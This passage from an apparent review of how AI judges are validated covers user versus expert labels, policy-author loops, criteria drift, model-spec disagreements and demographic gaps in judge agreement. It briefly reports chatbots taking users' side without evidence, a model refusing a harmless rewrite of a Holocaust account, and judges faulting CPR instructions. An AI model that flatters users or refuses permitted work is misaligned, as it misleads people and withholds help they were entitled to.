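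Developers usually want a judge to detect more than user satisfaction. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong one. Arena users seem to have missed factual errors, and the lay users in Szymanski and colleagues' nutrition group wrote no criteria about dietary safety. Some harms also appear only after the user has acted on the advice, long after voting.

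A defender of user labels could answer that people do not want to be misled, so a user who learned of the error would change their vote. Developers could test this by showing users an expert's correction and asking them to regrade the answer. Users would still decide, but with information they lacked the first time. This seems a good solution for errors such as a wrong dose or a false date, though it would make every label slower and more expensive to collect.

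It works less well for emotional support. A user might understand that a reply took their side without evidence and still want it. To overrule them, an expert would need to show that such replies leave people worse off, and Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards. Their annotators can establish that a reply endorsed someone's interpretation, but not whether a chatbot should be allowed to do so. Until there is better evidence of harm, it is safest to keep the two labels separate and report the judge's agreement with each.

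### Pooled users and individual users

Even a judge that agrees perfectly with users as a group may fit none of them well. Suppose three users compare the same 90 pairs of answers. On every pair, two agree and the third dissents, and each user dissents on 30 pairs. A judge that always matches the majority vote scores 100% against the pooled labels but agrees with each user on only 67% of pairs.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for such differences among 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models using each user's votes and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, the chess rating method, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from all the votes at once.

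Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that pooled rankings fail most users, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Users submitted 59 different prompts on average and the rankings covered 20 models, so a typical user saw each model only about six times. With so few votes, users' rankings would differ a good deal even if everyone had the same preferences. The two methods gave very different results from the same votes, which is another sign that the individual rankings are unstable.

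He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried to build judges that each predict one person's labels. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with "neutral" as a third option. Each person labelled 100 pairs per task. The researchers drew examples of the person's judgments from 40 of these pairs and tested the judge on the other 60. In some versions, the examples also included the person's spoken explanations or a record of how they used the labelling interface.

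Without any personal examples, the judges matched an individual's label 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, averaged across four models, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the setup that He and colleagues recommend, giving the judge eight examples with spoken explanations raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Records of mouse clicks and reading time often made predictions worse. Examples from the same individual worked better than examples from other people, by about three points on harmlessness and four on helpfulness, so at least some of the improvement came from learning about the individual.

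The improvement was modest on the items that mattered most, those where a person disagreed with the consensus. The personalised judges recovered that person's label about 36% of the time. He and colleagues point out that a judge following the consensus would score zero on these items, but picking one of the three options at random would score 33%. Overall, the personalised judges did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts the person's most common label.

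These annotators had not written the prompts, so the study shows how individual outsiders differ but not whether the people who wrote the prompts would be easier to predict. No annotator was asked to label the same items twice, so it is also unclear how much better a judge could have done. On both tasks, the people who disagreed with the consensus most often were harder to predict. A judge validated on pooled labels is also most likely to fail these people.

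## Policy authors as the reference

Users' preferences matter less when a judge applies a written rule. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to give "individual investment advice", and a 60-year-old user asks whether to hold shares. On one view, whether a direct answer breaks the rule depends on what the rule's author meant by "individual". The author's label is then correct, and everyone else's label is an estimate of it.

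The view is harder to defend when the author never thought about the case. An author asked about the 60-year-old may have to decide on the spot what the rule should cover. That decision can still be binding, but nobody could have worked it out from the text, so a judge that answered differently did not misread the policy.

### Recording beliefs or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators choose neither approach, so their labels neither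 capture the range of opinion nor reflect one consistently applied standard.

To illustrate the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply the criteria in detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
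| Control | Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. The figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the descriptive and control groups, so both did only slightly better than chance. Telling people to apply criteria made no difference unless the criteria were detailed.

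A low kappa means something different in each kind of annotation. In the descriptive group, a kappa of 0.20 suggests that people hold different beliefs about hate speech, although some of the disagreement may be carelessness. Training raters to agree would remove the differences the researcher wanted to record. In prescriptive annotation, disagreement is a fault to fix, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they used for each item, which would help locate the fault. If two raters cite the same guideline and still disagree, its wording is probably vague, and if they cite different guidelines, the two may conflict.

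Prescriptive raters can agree with each other and still disagree with the policy's author, because they may all misread the policy in the same way. A developer who relies on trained raters therefore still needs the author to label some of the same items. Descriptive labels, which record the raters' own views, are a worse substitute for the author's labels. If a policy bans only threats and the raters mark every insult as hateful, a judge that applies the policy perfectly will look too lenient.

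### The policy loop

Content moderation teams have turned the comparison between author and judge into a way of editing the rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. Policy experts write a guideline, pick a small number of examples and label them. This is the "golden set".
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
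3. The experts examine the disagreements, ask the model for its reasoning and clarify the policy where the wording was ambiguous. They repeat the second and third steps until the policy satisfies them.

OpenAI claimed that this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. Ordinary validation treats a disagreement as the judge's error, but in the loop the experts may instead find fault with the policy text and rewrite the rule rather than correct the judge. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that writing a policy and putting it into operation used to be separate roles with little collaboration. When the policy text becomes part of the model's prompt, editing the policy also changes the enforcement system.

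Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, automated more of the loop. They wanted a small model that would apply whatever policy it received, so they trained it on the same content under contradictory policies. This required many policies with clear answers, which they produced by a method called binocular labeling. They drafted a policy and had a language model paraphrase it. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the same content under both versions. Staff reviewed only the items whose two labels differed, revised the draft and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9.

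That stopping rule is weaker than Chakrabarti and colleagues' own standard for a clear policy, which requires human readers to reach an F1 of at least 0.9 with one another. The loop measures only how far an AI system agrees with itself across two wordings. If SafetyKit misread both versions in the same way, no item would have reached a human reviewer. On the team's own hate speech test set, CoPE scored an F1 of 91% and GPT-4o 87%, but both scored 84% on Ethos, a public set labelled by other researchers. CoPE may have led on the team's set because it had learned its makers' way of reading policies as well as the general skill of reading them.

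OpenAI released two policy-reading models of its own in October 2025. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), it gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the golden labels for all of them. The two released models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%, and an internal model called Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that was right on each of five policies 86% of the time, independently, would match all five on only 47% of inputs. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so readers can use the scores to rank the models but not to tell how often any of them misapplies a single policy.

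According to the same report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform models that reason from the policy text, presumably because the examples carry information about the policy that its wording leaves out. *Case as Judge* (2026) goes further and replaces the policy text with a store of labelled precedents. A new item receives the votes of sufficiently similar past cases, and changing the policy means relabelling the precedents. The paper avoids policy text because small changes in wording can alter a model's decision on the same content. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) also concludes that a policy in a prompt is not stable enough on its own.

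### Criteria that change during grading

The loop assumes that the experts know what they want before they see the model's labels. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work this out while grading. The researchers gave nine industry practitioners a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria for good outputs and writes a test for each, as code or as a prompt for an AI judge. The user grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those grades. The practitioners spent up to 40 minutes on a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

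Shankar and colleagues observed what they call criteria drift. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

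The practitioners also meant different things by the same words. All of them had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" while another wanted it to extract "Nike" and drop the symbol. EvalGen generated the same test for both, which checked for the hashtag character and so suited only the second. When asked whether the finished tests matched their grades, the nine practitioners gave scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the practitioners' uncertainty about their own criteria.

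This kind of drift can be an improvement. A grader who notices that the hashtag rule is ambiguous has learned something about what they wanted. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to assess, because it may correct an overly strict standard or just excuse what the model tends to do. Either way, labels from the start of the session follow a different rule from labels at the end, so a judge that applies the final rule correctly will disagree with the early ones. The obvious remedy is to grade some outputs first, write down the criteria, then regrade everything under the final version. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

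Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stop changing with more time, since the criteria depended on the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to a court, where new cases continue to test what a law means. Forty minutes with an unfamiliar task is limited evidence for so general a claim, and the criteria of someone who has enforced a policy for years may drift far less. But the comparison also suggests that a developer can manage drift by fixing the criteria for each round of validation and recording which version the labels follow.

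### One person with the final say

When several people understand a rule differently, a developer can choose one person whose judgment to use. Hamel Husain, who writes about evaluating AI products, recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies in hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025). He advises them to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. This expert hears other people's views but has the last word on what counts as good. Husain thinks a team that feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction may have given its product too broad a scope. He accepts that a company working across several fields or cultures may need several annotators, who should then measure their agreement with something like Cohen's kappa.

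The advice suits a small company because the expert's decisions in effect become the policy. But it removes disagreement from the labels without making the rule any clearer, and it leaves the developer with no baseline for how often humans agree with each other.

The developer can get a partial substitute for the baseline by having the expert regrade a sample some weeks later without seeing the earlier grades. Suppose the grades are pass or fail, and the expert gives the same grade on 90% of the items. If the slips are random and equally likely both times, about 5% of the grades in each round are slips, and a judge that always gave the grade the expert intended would match about 95% of the expert's actual grades. Regrading won't reveal a blind spot that the expert has both times. If someone else wrote the policy, regrading also won't show whether the expert reads the policy as its author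 intended.

### Judges that disagree about a model specification

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI models to behave. Because a specification can contain dozens of principles, developers and researchers use AI judges to check responses against it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how much such judges agree. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, collected answers from five OpenAI models, and gave three judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges labelled each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

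Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of answers and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42. Claude was the strictest, but this explains only part of the disagreement. If the agreement figures also count "ambiguous" as a flag, Claude flagged and o3 passed about 22% of all answers, while the reverse happened on about 10%.

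The examples show how both verdicts can be reasonable. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The o3 judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the Spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. In another case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude instead cited an exception that allows the assistant to transform text the user provides.

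Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the Spec rather than oversight. They had chosen difficult requests, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. The comparison doesn't show which interpretation is correct, because that would require OpenAI's rulings on the same answers.

Sometimes a judge follows a policy's wording but seems to miss its purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models against the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the main result, each developer's own model judged answers from that developer's models against its specification. Anthropic's models complied on 82% of tests, OpenAI's on 76% and Google's on 64%. Many models scored badly on OpenAI's instruction to prevent imminent harm, which also limits the assistant to generic advice with a disclaimer.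 In one case, the judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR.

Ahmed and colleagues consider this a mistake, because CPR prevents the very harm the instruction is about. The judges did follow the instruction's wording, though. Whoever wrote it may not have meant to forbid CPR, or may have had a reason to keep a chatbot from teaching it. The literal reading and the apparent purpose give opposite labels, and the instruction's author is the one who can say which to use. This part of the audit used no human compliance labels in its scores, so any misreading by a judge directly affected the results.

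*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a way to find such cases using a hypothetical set of reasonable interpreters, each with a defensible method of reading the rules. The spread of their verdicts is measured as entropy. If nine in ten interpreters say that an answer breaks the rule, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If they split evenly, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. A developer could send the policy author only the items with high entropy.

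This works only if the interpreters differ the way people do, and AI judges may not. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the regulations prescribed how to grade, all 29 agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75. Where the regulations were silent, the third examiner read the rubric differently from the other two. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 gave grades in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. Larger and more expensive models were no different.

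A developer who polled those 26 models would have thought the rubric fairly clear. If the rubric's author had meant what the third examiner took it to mean, nearly every judge would have been wrong on those items, and comparing the judges with the examiners' majority vote would not have revealed the error. Fifteen answers from one exam are not enough to show how common this is.

### What the public prefers and what the Model Spec requires

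Developers can also ask whether other people want the rule. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts by preference and explained the choices. The prompts covered subjects where the ideal behaviour is a matter of opinion. OpenAI then had an AI judge, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to the Spec.

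Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on the principles about honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals to clarify the existing text or change a principle. After an internal review, it adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

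In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the study compares descriptive labels from the public with prescriptive labels from a judge. A mismatch could therefore mean that people dislike the rule, that the ranker misinterpreted it, or that the rule does not cover the case. OpenAI acknowledges that different models would interpret the Spec differently and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. That training may have raised the 80% figure, because the ranker could have matched the participants by predicting what people like instead of applying the Spec.

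OpenAI's staff had access to what the company calls the "gold-standard intended interpretation" during the internal review. They could not supply it for the hundreds of thousands of rankings that the earlier stage required, so OpenAI used the ranker instead. A sample of staff rankings would have shown how well the ranker matched their judgment and helped separate public disagreement with the Spec from the ranker's mistakes.

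### Fitting the rule to the judge

An author who can edit the rule can make a judge look better than it is. Each round of the policy loop removes disagreements from the golden set, so agreement on that set will rise even if the author only adds clauses that cover those items. Authors may also change their labels after reading a model's persuasive explanation. Chakrabarti and colleagues revised their policies partly so that SafetyKit could interpret them more accurately, and the practitioners who relaxed their proper-noun rule were adapting it to GPT-3.5-Turbo's output.

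Revising a policy after a model misreads it is reasonable, because a rule ought to be clear enough to apply and the misreading often exposes wording that would confuse people too. The final score on the golden set is still not a fair test, so the author should stop editing, label a fresh sample without seeing the judge's answers, and report agreement on that sample alone. It would also help to report how many of the author's own labels changed during the revisions, since many changes suggest that the author adopted the judge's readings, rather than that the new wording led the judge to apply the policy as the author does. If new human readers also apply the final text as its author does, the wording is clear to people as well as to one model.

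Fresh labels don't show what the author left out to make the rule easier to apply. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided criteria that required a reader to judge whether a claim was true or what its writer intended. Leaving these out makes labels more consistent, but a platform may care about both truth and intent. A message such as "see you after school" can be harassment or a friendly plan, depending on who sent it and why. If a policy ignores intent, a judge could agree perfectly with its author and still miss much of what the platform wanted to stop.

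### Whether the rule is legitimate

Even an AI judge that applies a rule exactly as its author meant may be enforcing a bad rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues state that it was "immaterial to the training process" whether their policies were wise. That is reasonable for training a model to follow instructions, but the people whose posts the model removes have a stake in the policy's content. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to encode can disregard minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related worry about terms that reasonable people read differently. When an American judge asked a language model whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, the model gave an unqualified answer, but it gave the opposite answer under other prompts. A single confident answer hides the other reading and takes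 the decision away from the people who should debate it.

The usual reply is that agreement with the policy's author shows only whether the judge applies the rule, not whether anybody should have adopted it. Keeping these questions separate lets critics tell whether a bad decision came from the policy or from its enforcement. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so people can challenge it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the same case for publishing the Spec.

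Publishing a policy helps only to the extent that its text matches the standard the judge has to meet. If the correct label is what the author privately meant, an outsider who reads the policy carefully can still be wrong about what it forbids. Authors who want their labels to serve as ground truth should therefore publish their rulings on difficult cases, with reasons. The collective alignment study went further by asking outsiders for their preferences, but OpenAI chose the prompts, decided which proposals to adopt, and did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI lists legitimacy as an unresolved concern, partly because people may find a heavily automated process hard to interpret.

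## Annotators' demographics and beliefs

Two crowdworkers or two users can label the same text differently because they differ in age, race, education or beliefs. An AI judge may therefore agree with some raters in a pool more than others, so its overall agreement with the pool depends partly on who is in it.

### Raters who see the same text differently

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied how raters' beliefs and identities affect their labels for toxic language. Beliefs explain the labels more directly than demographics do. If a rater thinks slurs are harmless jokes, that opinion accounts for the label, while the rater's age or race only makes the opinion more or less likely. Studies of AI judges have nevertheless mostly grouped raters by demographics, partly because that is what the available datasets record.

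DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*, is the dataset best suited to comparing groups of raters. Its smaller version contains 350 conversations in which crowdworkers discussed sensitive topics with the chatbot LaMDA. A separate set of 112 crowdworkers rated the chatbot's replies for harm, unfair bias, misinformation and other problems, and a reply counts as unsafe for a rater who reported any of these problems. Every rater saw every conversation, so no group rated harder items than another.

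Demographic groups did differ in their ratings. For example, an earlier analysis cited in *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) found that white men were more likely than others to rate a conversation safe. Replacing the crowd with experts would not settle whose view is correct. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compared more than 100 diverse crowd raters with trust-and-safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations and argues against treating the experts' labels as the truth by default.

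### Measuring whose labels a judge matches

To find out whose labels a judge matches, researchers split the human labels by group and compute the judge's agreement with each group on the same items. They may count exact matches, measure the distance between the judge's rating and each person's, or correlate the judge's ratings with the group's average.

A judge can agree with one group of annotators more than another for reasons unrelated to the judge's outlook. If one group labelled harder items, the judge will match that group's labels less often. If a group's members disagree with one another, no judge can match most of them. Researchers therefore use a regression to predict whether the judge matches a label, based on the annotator's group, the item's difficulty and the group's consistency. The coefficient for the group estimates the gap in agreement that remains when difficulty and consistency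 are equal.

The number of raters also matters when the comparison uses group averages, since an average is easier to match than one person's label. If every rater correlates at *r* with the judge and at ρ with every other rater, the judge's correlation with the average of *n* raters is:

r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With *r* and ρ both at 0.4, this gives 0.40 for a group with one rater per item and 0.57 for a group with six. The judge would seem to favour the second group even though it matches every individual rater equally well.

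*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with human raters, using about 220,000 labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Both models correlated less with Black raters' average ratings than with White raters' in all five datasets, and no other gap was as consistent in direction. In POPQUORN, a dataset built to study rater demographics, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.42 with Black raters' averages and 0.67 with White raters'. Part of that difference probably arises because White raters made up 79% of the dataset, so their averages usually included more people.

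Alipour and colleagues' regression avoids this problem because it treats each label separately. Demographics and the choice of dataset explained very little of whether a judge matched a label (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means the predictors explain nothing). The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when they controlled for the label itself and added three predictors: the item's difficulty, the rater's agreement with their own group, and the rater's sensitivity, meaning how offensive the rater found a text compared with its other raters.

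The racial gap remained after they added these controls. The odds of a match were about 7% lower for Black raters than for White raters before the controls and about 11% lower after them. If a judge matched 60% of White raters' labels, 11% lower odds would mean it matched about 57% of Black raters' labels. If members of a group find a text more offensive because of what they have experienced, controlling for sensitivity removes part of the difference that the researchers set out to measure.

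### Chatbot safety

Movva and colleagues compared five models with the DICES raters. GPT-4 did best with a prompt that asked it to analyse the conversation first. Its safe-or-unsafe verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the average of all 112 raters, compared with 0.51 for the median rater.

They then computed GPT-4's correlation with the average rating of each of ten groups defined by race and gender. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the demographic labels among the raters 5,000 times and recomputed the correlations each time. All ten real correlations fell within the range that covered 99% of the shuffled ones. The ranges were wide, however. For Latinx women, it ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of nearly 0.1. Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to show whether such gaps exist. (A later paper describes them as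 having found significant disparities, which is a mistake.)

Race and gender were also weak predictors of how closely GPT-4 would match an individual rater. The standard deviation of individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across the whole pool and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the groups.

GPT-4 did differ from the pool as a whole. It rated 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. In the 21 conversations where GPT-4 was stricter, the chatbot had usually made a biased statement that raters did not find harmful, or had failed to denounce a hateful remark by the user. These look like differences in values that a judge could have with every demographic group equally.

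*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from DICES, using a test that puts the burden of proof on the judge. The test replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks that agreement among the labels falls by no more than a small permitted amount. Four models passed when the test used all the raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

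The two results are compatible. Movva and colleagues looked for proof of a gap, while Omar and colleagues required proof that the judge was good enough, so a shortage of data made a judge more likely to pass the first test and fail the second. The permitted loss is also smaller for a group whose members agree more with one another. Failing in one group is therefore a reason to collect more labels from it, but does not establish that the judge treats that group worse.

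### Offensive, toxic and impolite text

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that demographics hardly matter, in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had three models label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts per dataset. They then used regression to predict whether a model's label matched a given rater's. The predictors were the rater's gender, race and education, the prompt, and the text's label entropy, which measures how much its raters disagreed.

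Label entropy was by far the strongest predictor. The estimated probabilities of agreement with a demographic group ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference between groups. The direction of the gaps also changed with the dataset. The models matched White raters more often on offensiveness and politeness, but non-White raters more often in one of the toxicity datasets. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is "not a substantial concern".

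The comparison with entropy is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. If ten raters split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", either answer matches exactly five of them, while a competent judge will usually match all ten when they are unanimous. Entropy would therefore strongly predict a judge's agreement with raters even if the judge sided with one group whenever the groups disagreed. The small size of the group differences is better evidence, but Brown and colleagues sorted raters only into White and non-White.

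Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, show that this grouping can hide differences between racial groups. They used the offensiveness and politeness ratings in POPQUORN, which Brown and colleagues had also included, but analyzed each racial group separately. They measured how far the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were from each person's on a five-point scale. On offensiveness, the models were 0.22 and 0.19 points further from Black raters than from White raters, and on politeness 0.14 and 0.15 points. For Asian raters, the differences ranged from −0.08 to 0.09 and none was statistically significant, so combining Black and Asian raters would dilute the gap for Black raters.

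Age may matter as much as race. On offensiveness, the distance between a rater's ratings and the model's grew by about 0.01 points with each year of the rater's age, so a 65-year-old's ratings would be about 0.4 points further from the model's than a 25-year-old's. On politeness, the models were furthest from people who had not finished high school, but this group supplied only 76 of 11,151 labels. Gender had no significant effect on either task. Together, the demographic variables explained little of the variation in distance, as in the analysis by Alipour and colleagues.

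### Comparing whole groups of labels

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports the largest comparison of models. It covers 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow requests. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails. The human data consisted of 43,402 labels from 971 people.

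The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each of the five points on the scale, rather than a single answer. They compared these probabilities with the spread of labels from each demographic group. Their score is 1 when the two match exactly, and it falls depending on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make them match.

On average, the models scored higher with White raters than with Black raters, by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The first gap is equivalent to moving a little over a third of the probability by one point on the scale, and the second to moving just under a fifth. Gender gaps averaged less than 0.01. With the three tasks combined, every model was closest to college-educated raters. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the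 youngest.

The pattern was less uniform on offensiveness. The White-Black gap for instruction-tuned models fell to 0.023, and only nine of the twelve models were closer to White raters. Nine were also closer to people with a high-school education or less than to college graduates. The group a judge seems closest to can therefore change with the question.

The number of raters again distorts the size of the gaps. When a group has five labels for a text, the labels spread over several points of the scale, which makes the group easier to match than one with a single label. When the researchers kept one random label per group for each text, the gaps for base models shrank substantially and a few reversed. The racial gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but none reversed. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore draw conclusions from the order of the groups but not from the size of the gaps,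 so the difference between 0.089 and 0.047 is not evidence that instruction tuning halves racial bias.

### Telling the judge whom to imitate

A developer who lacks raters from some group might tell the judge to answer as a member of that group, with a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are Black". Researchers call this demographic or sociodemographic prompting. Schäfer and colleagues found that adding such profiles changed the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude by between 0.16 and 0.25 points on average. But placebo profiles, which listed details such as a star sign, a house number and a favourite colour, sometimes changed the ratings more. The size of a change therefore does not show that the model has adopted the group's point of view.

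Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether demographic profiles moved the judge closer to the real labels from the group each profile named. The profiles did so for ten of the eleven base models, and the average effect was positive for every demographic group. Of the twelve instruction-tuned models, five improved, two did not change and five got worse. The instruction-tuned results matter most in practice because most developers use such models as judges.

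Among these models, profiles helped with White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but hurt with Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. On offensiveness, the score against Black raters fell by 0.074 with a Black profile, and the score against Black women fell by 0.087 when the profile gave both race and gender. On politeness, no minority profile hurt. Presenting the profile as an interview in which the model describes itself made the results worse.

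The profiles mostly made the models rate text as more offensive, whether or not people in the named group rated it that way. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's ratings averaged only 0.003 above those of all raters, yet a profile of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Black raters' ratings averaged 0.052 above those of all raters, and a profile of a Black person raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as the models acting on a stereotype of the group.

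Exaggeration alone does not explain why the Black profile made ratings worse. The profile would improve a judge that started at the overall human average, moving it from 0.052 below Black raters to 0.028 above them. It makes the average rating worse only if the judge already rates text more than 0.012 above the human average. This fits the paper's description of the profiles as moving instruction-tuned models away from the human ratings. On politeness, the models started far too low, so profiles that raised their ratings usually helped, even when the group rated emails as less polite than average.

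Demographic prompting is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting people from the group, as Occhipinti and colleagues also say. Models also seem poor at identifying when groups disagree. In Movva and colleagues' study, GPT-4 could not predict which conversations Black, Asian or Latinx raters would find more unsafe than white raters did.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | Material | Compared with | Race result |
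|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | DICES | Group averages | No detectable gap |
| Alipour and colleagues | Five datasets, including POPQUORN | Group averages and individual labels | Closer to White than Black raters |
| Brown and colleagues | Four datasets, two from POPQUORN | Individual labels, exact matches | Small gaps between White and non-White raters, in both directions |
| Schäfer and colleagues | POPQUORN | Individual labels, by distance | Closer to White than Black raters |
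| Occhipinti and colleagues | POPQUORN and tweets | Spread of each group's labels | Closer to White than Black raters on average |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in statistical power. DICES has about 11 raters in each of its ten groups, while Alipour and colleagues had enough labels to detect a difference of a few percentage points. A gap of the size they found could exist in DICES but be undetectable.

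The choice of metric also affects how much a judge appears to favor one group's ratings. Suppose a judge rates a comment 2 out of 5, a White rater gives it 3 and a Black rater gives it 5. An exact-match analysis counts one miss for each rater, whereas a distance analysis puts the judge three times as far from the Black rater as from the White rater. Comparing whole distributions can also reveal differences that averages hide. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment rated by four men and four women. The men all rated it near the middle of the scale, while two women chose the lowest rating and one chose the highest. Both groups had the same average. With only four people in each group, the difference in spread could be chance.

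The tasks also differ, and a model closer to White raters on politeness may not be closer to them on toxicity. Still, the White-Black gap has appeared under several metrics, which makes it more credible than the other demographic gaps.

The studies that found this gap are not independent, though, because they all used POPQUORN. Black raters supplied about 12% of the offensiveness labels that Schäfer and colleagues sampled. If every rater had labelled the same amount, a little over 30 of the dataset's 262 offensiveness raters would be Black. Testing 23 models on their labels gives good evidence about the models but no more evidence about Black readers in general. The best evidence that the gap extends beyond POPQUORN is that it also appears in the other four datasets Alipour and colleagues used.

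None of the five studies grouped raters by belief, so they don't show whether a judge agrees more with, say, people who think free speech should protect insults. Alipour and colleagues suggest that attitudes to free speech may account for some of the variation they could not explain. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work in which people's values and past labels predicted their judgments better than demographics did. Beliefs may predict which raters agree with a judge better than race or gender does, but none of the five studies tested this.

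### What a gap says about bias

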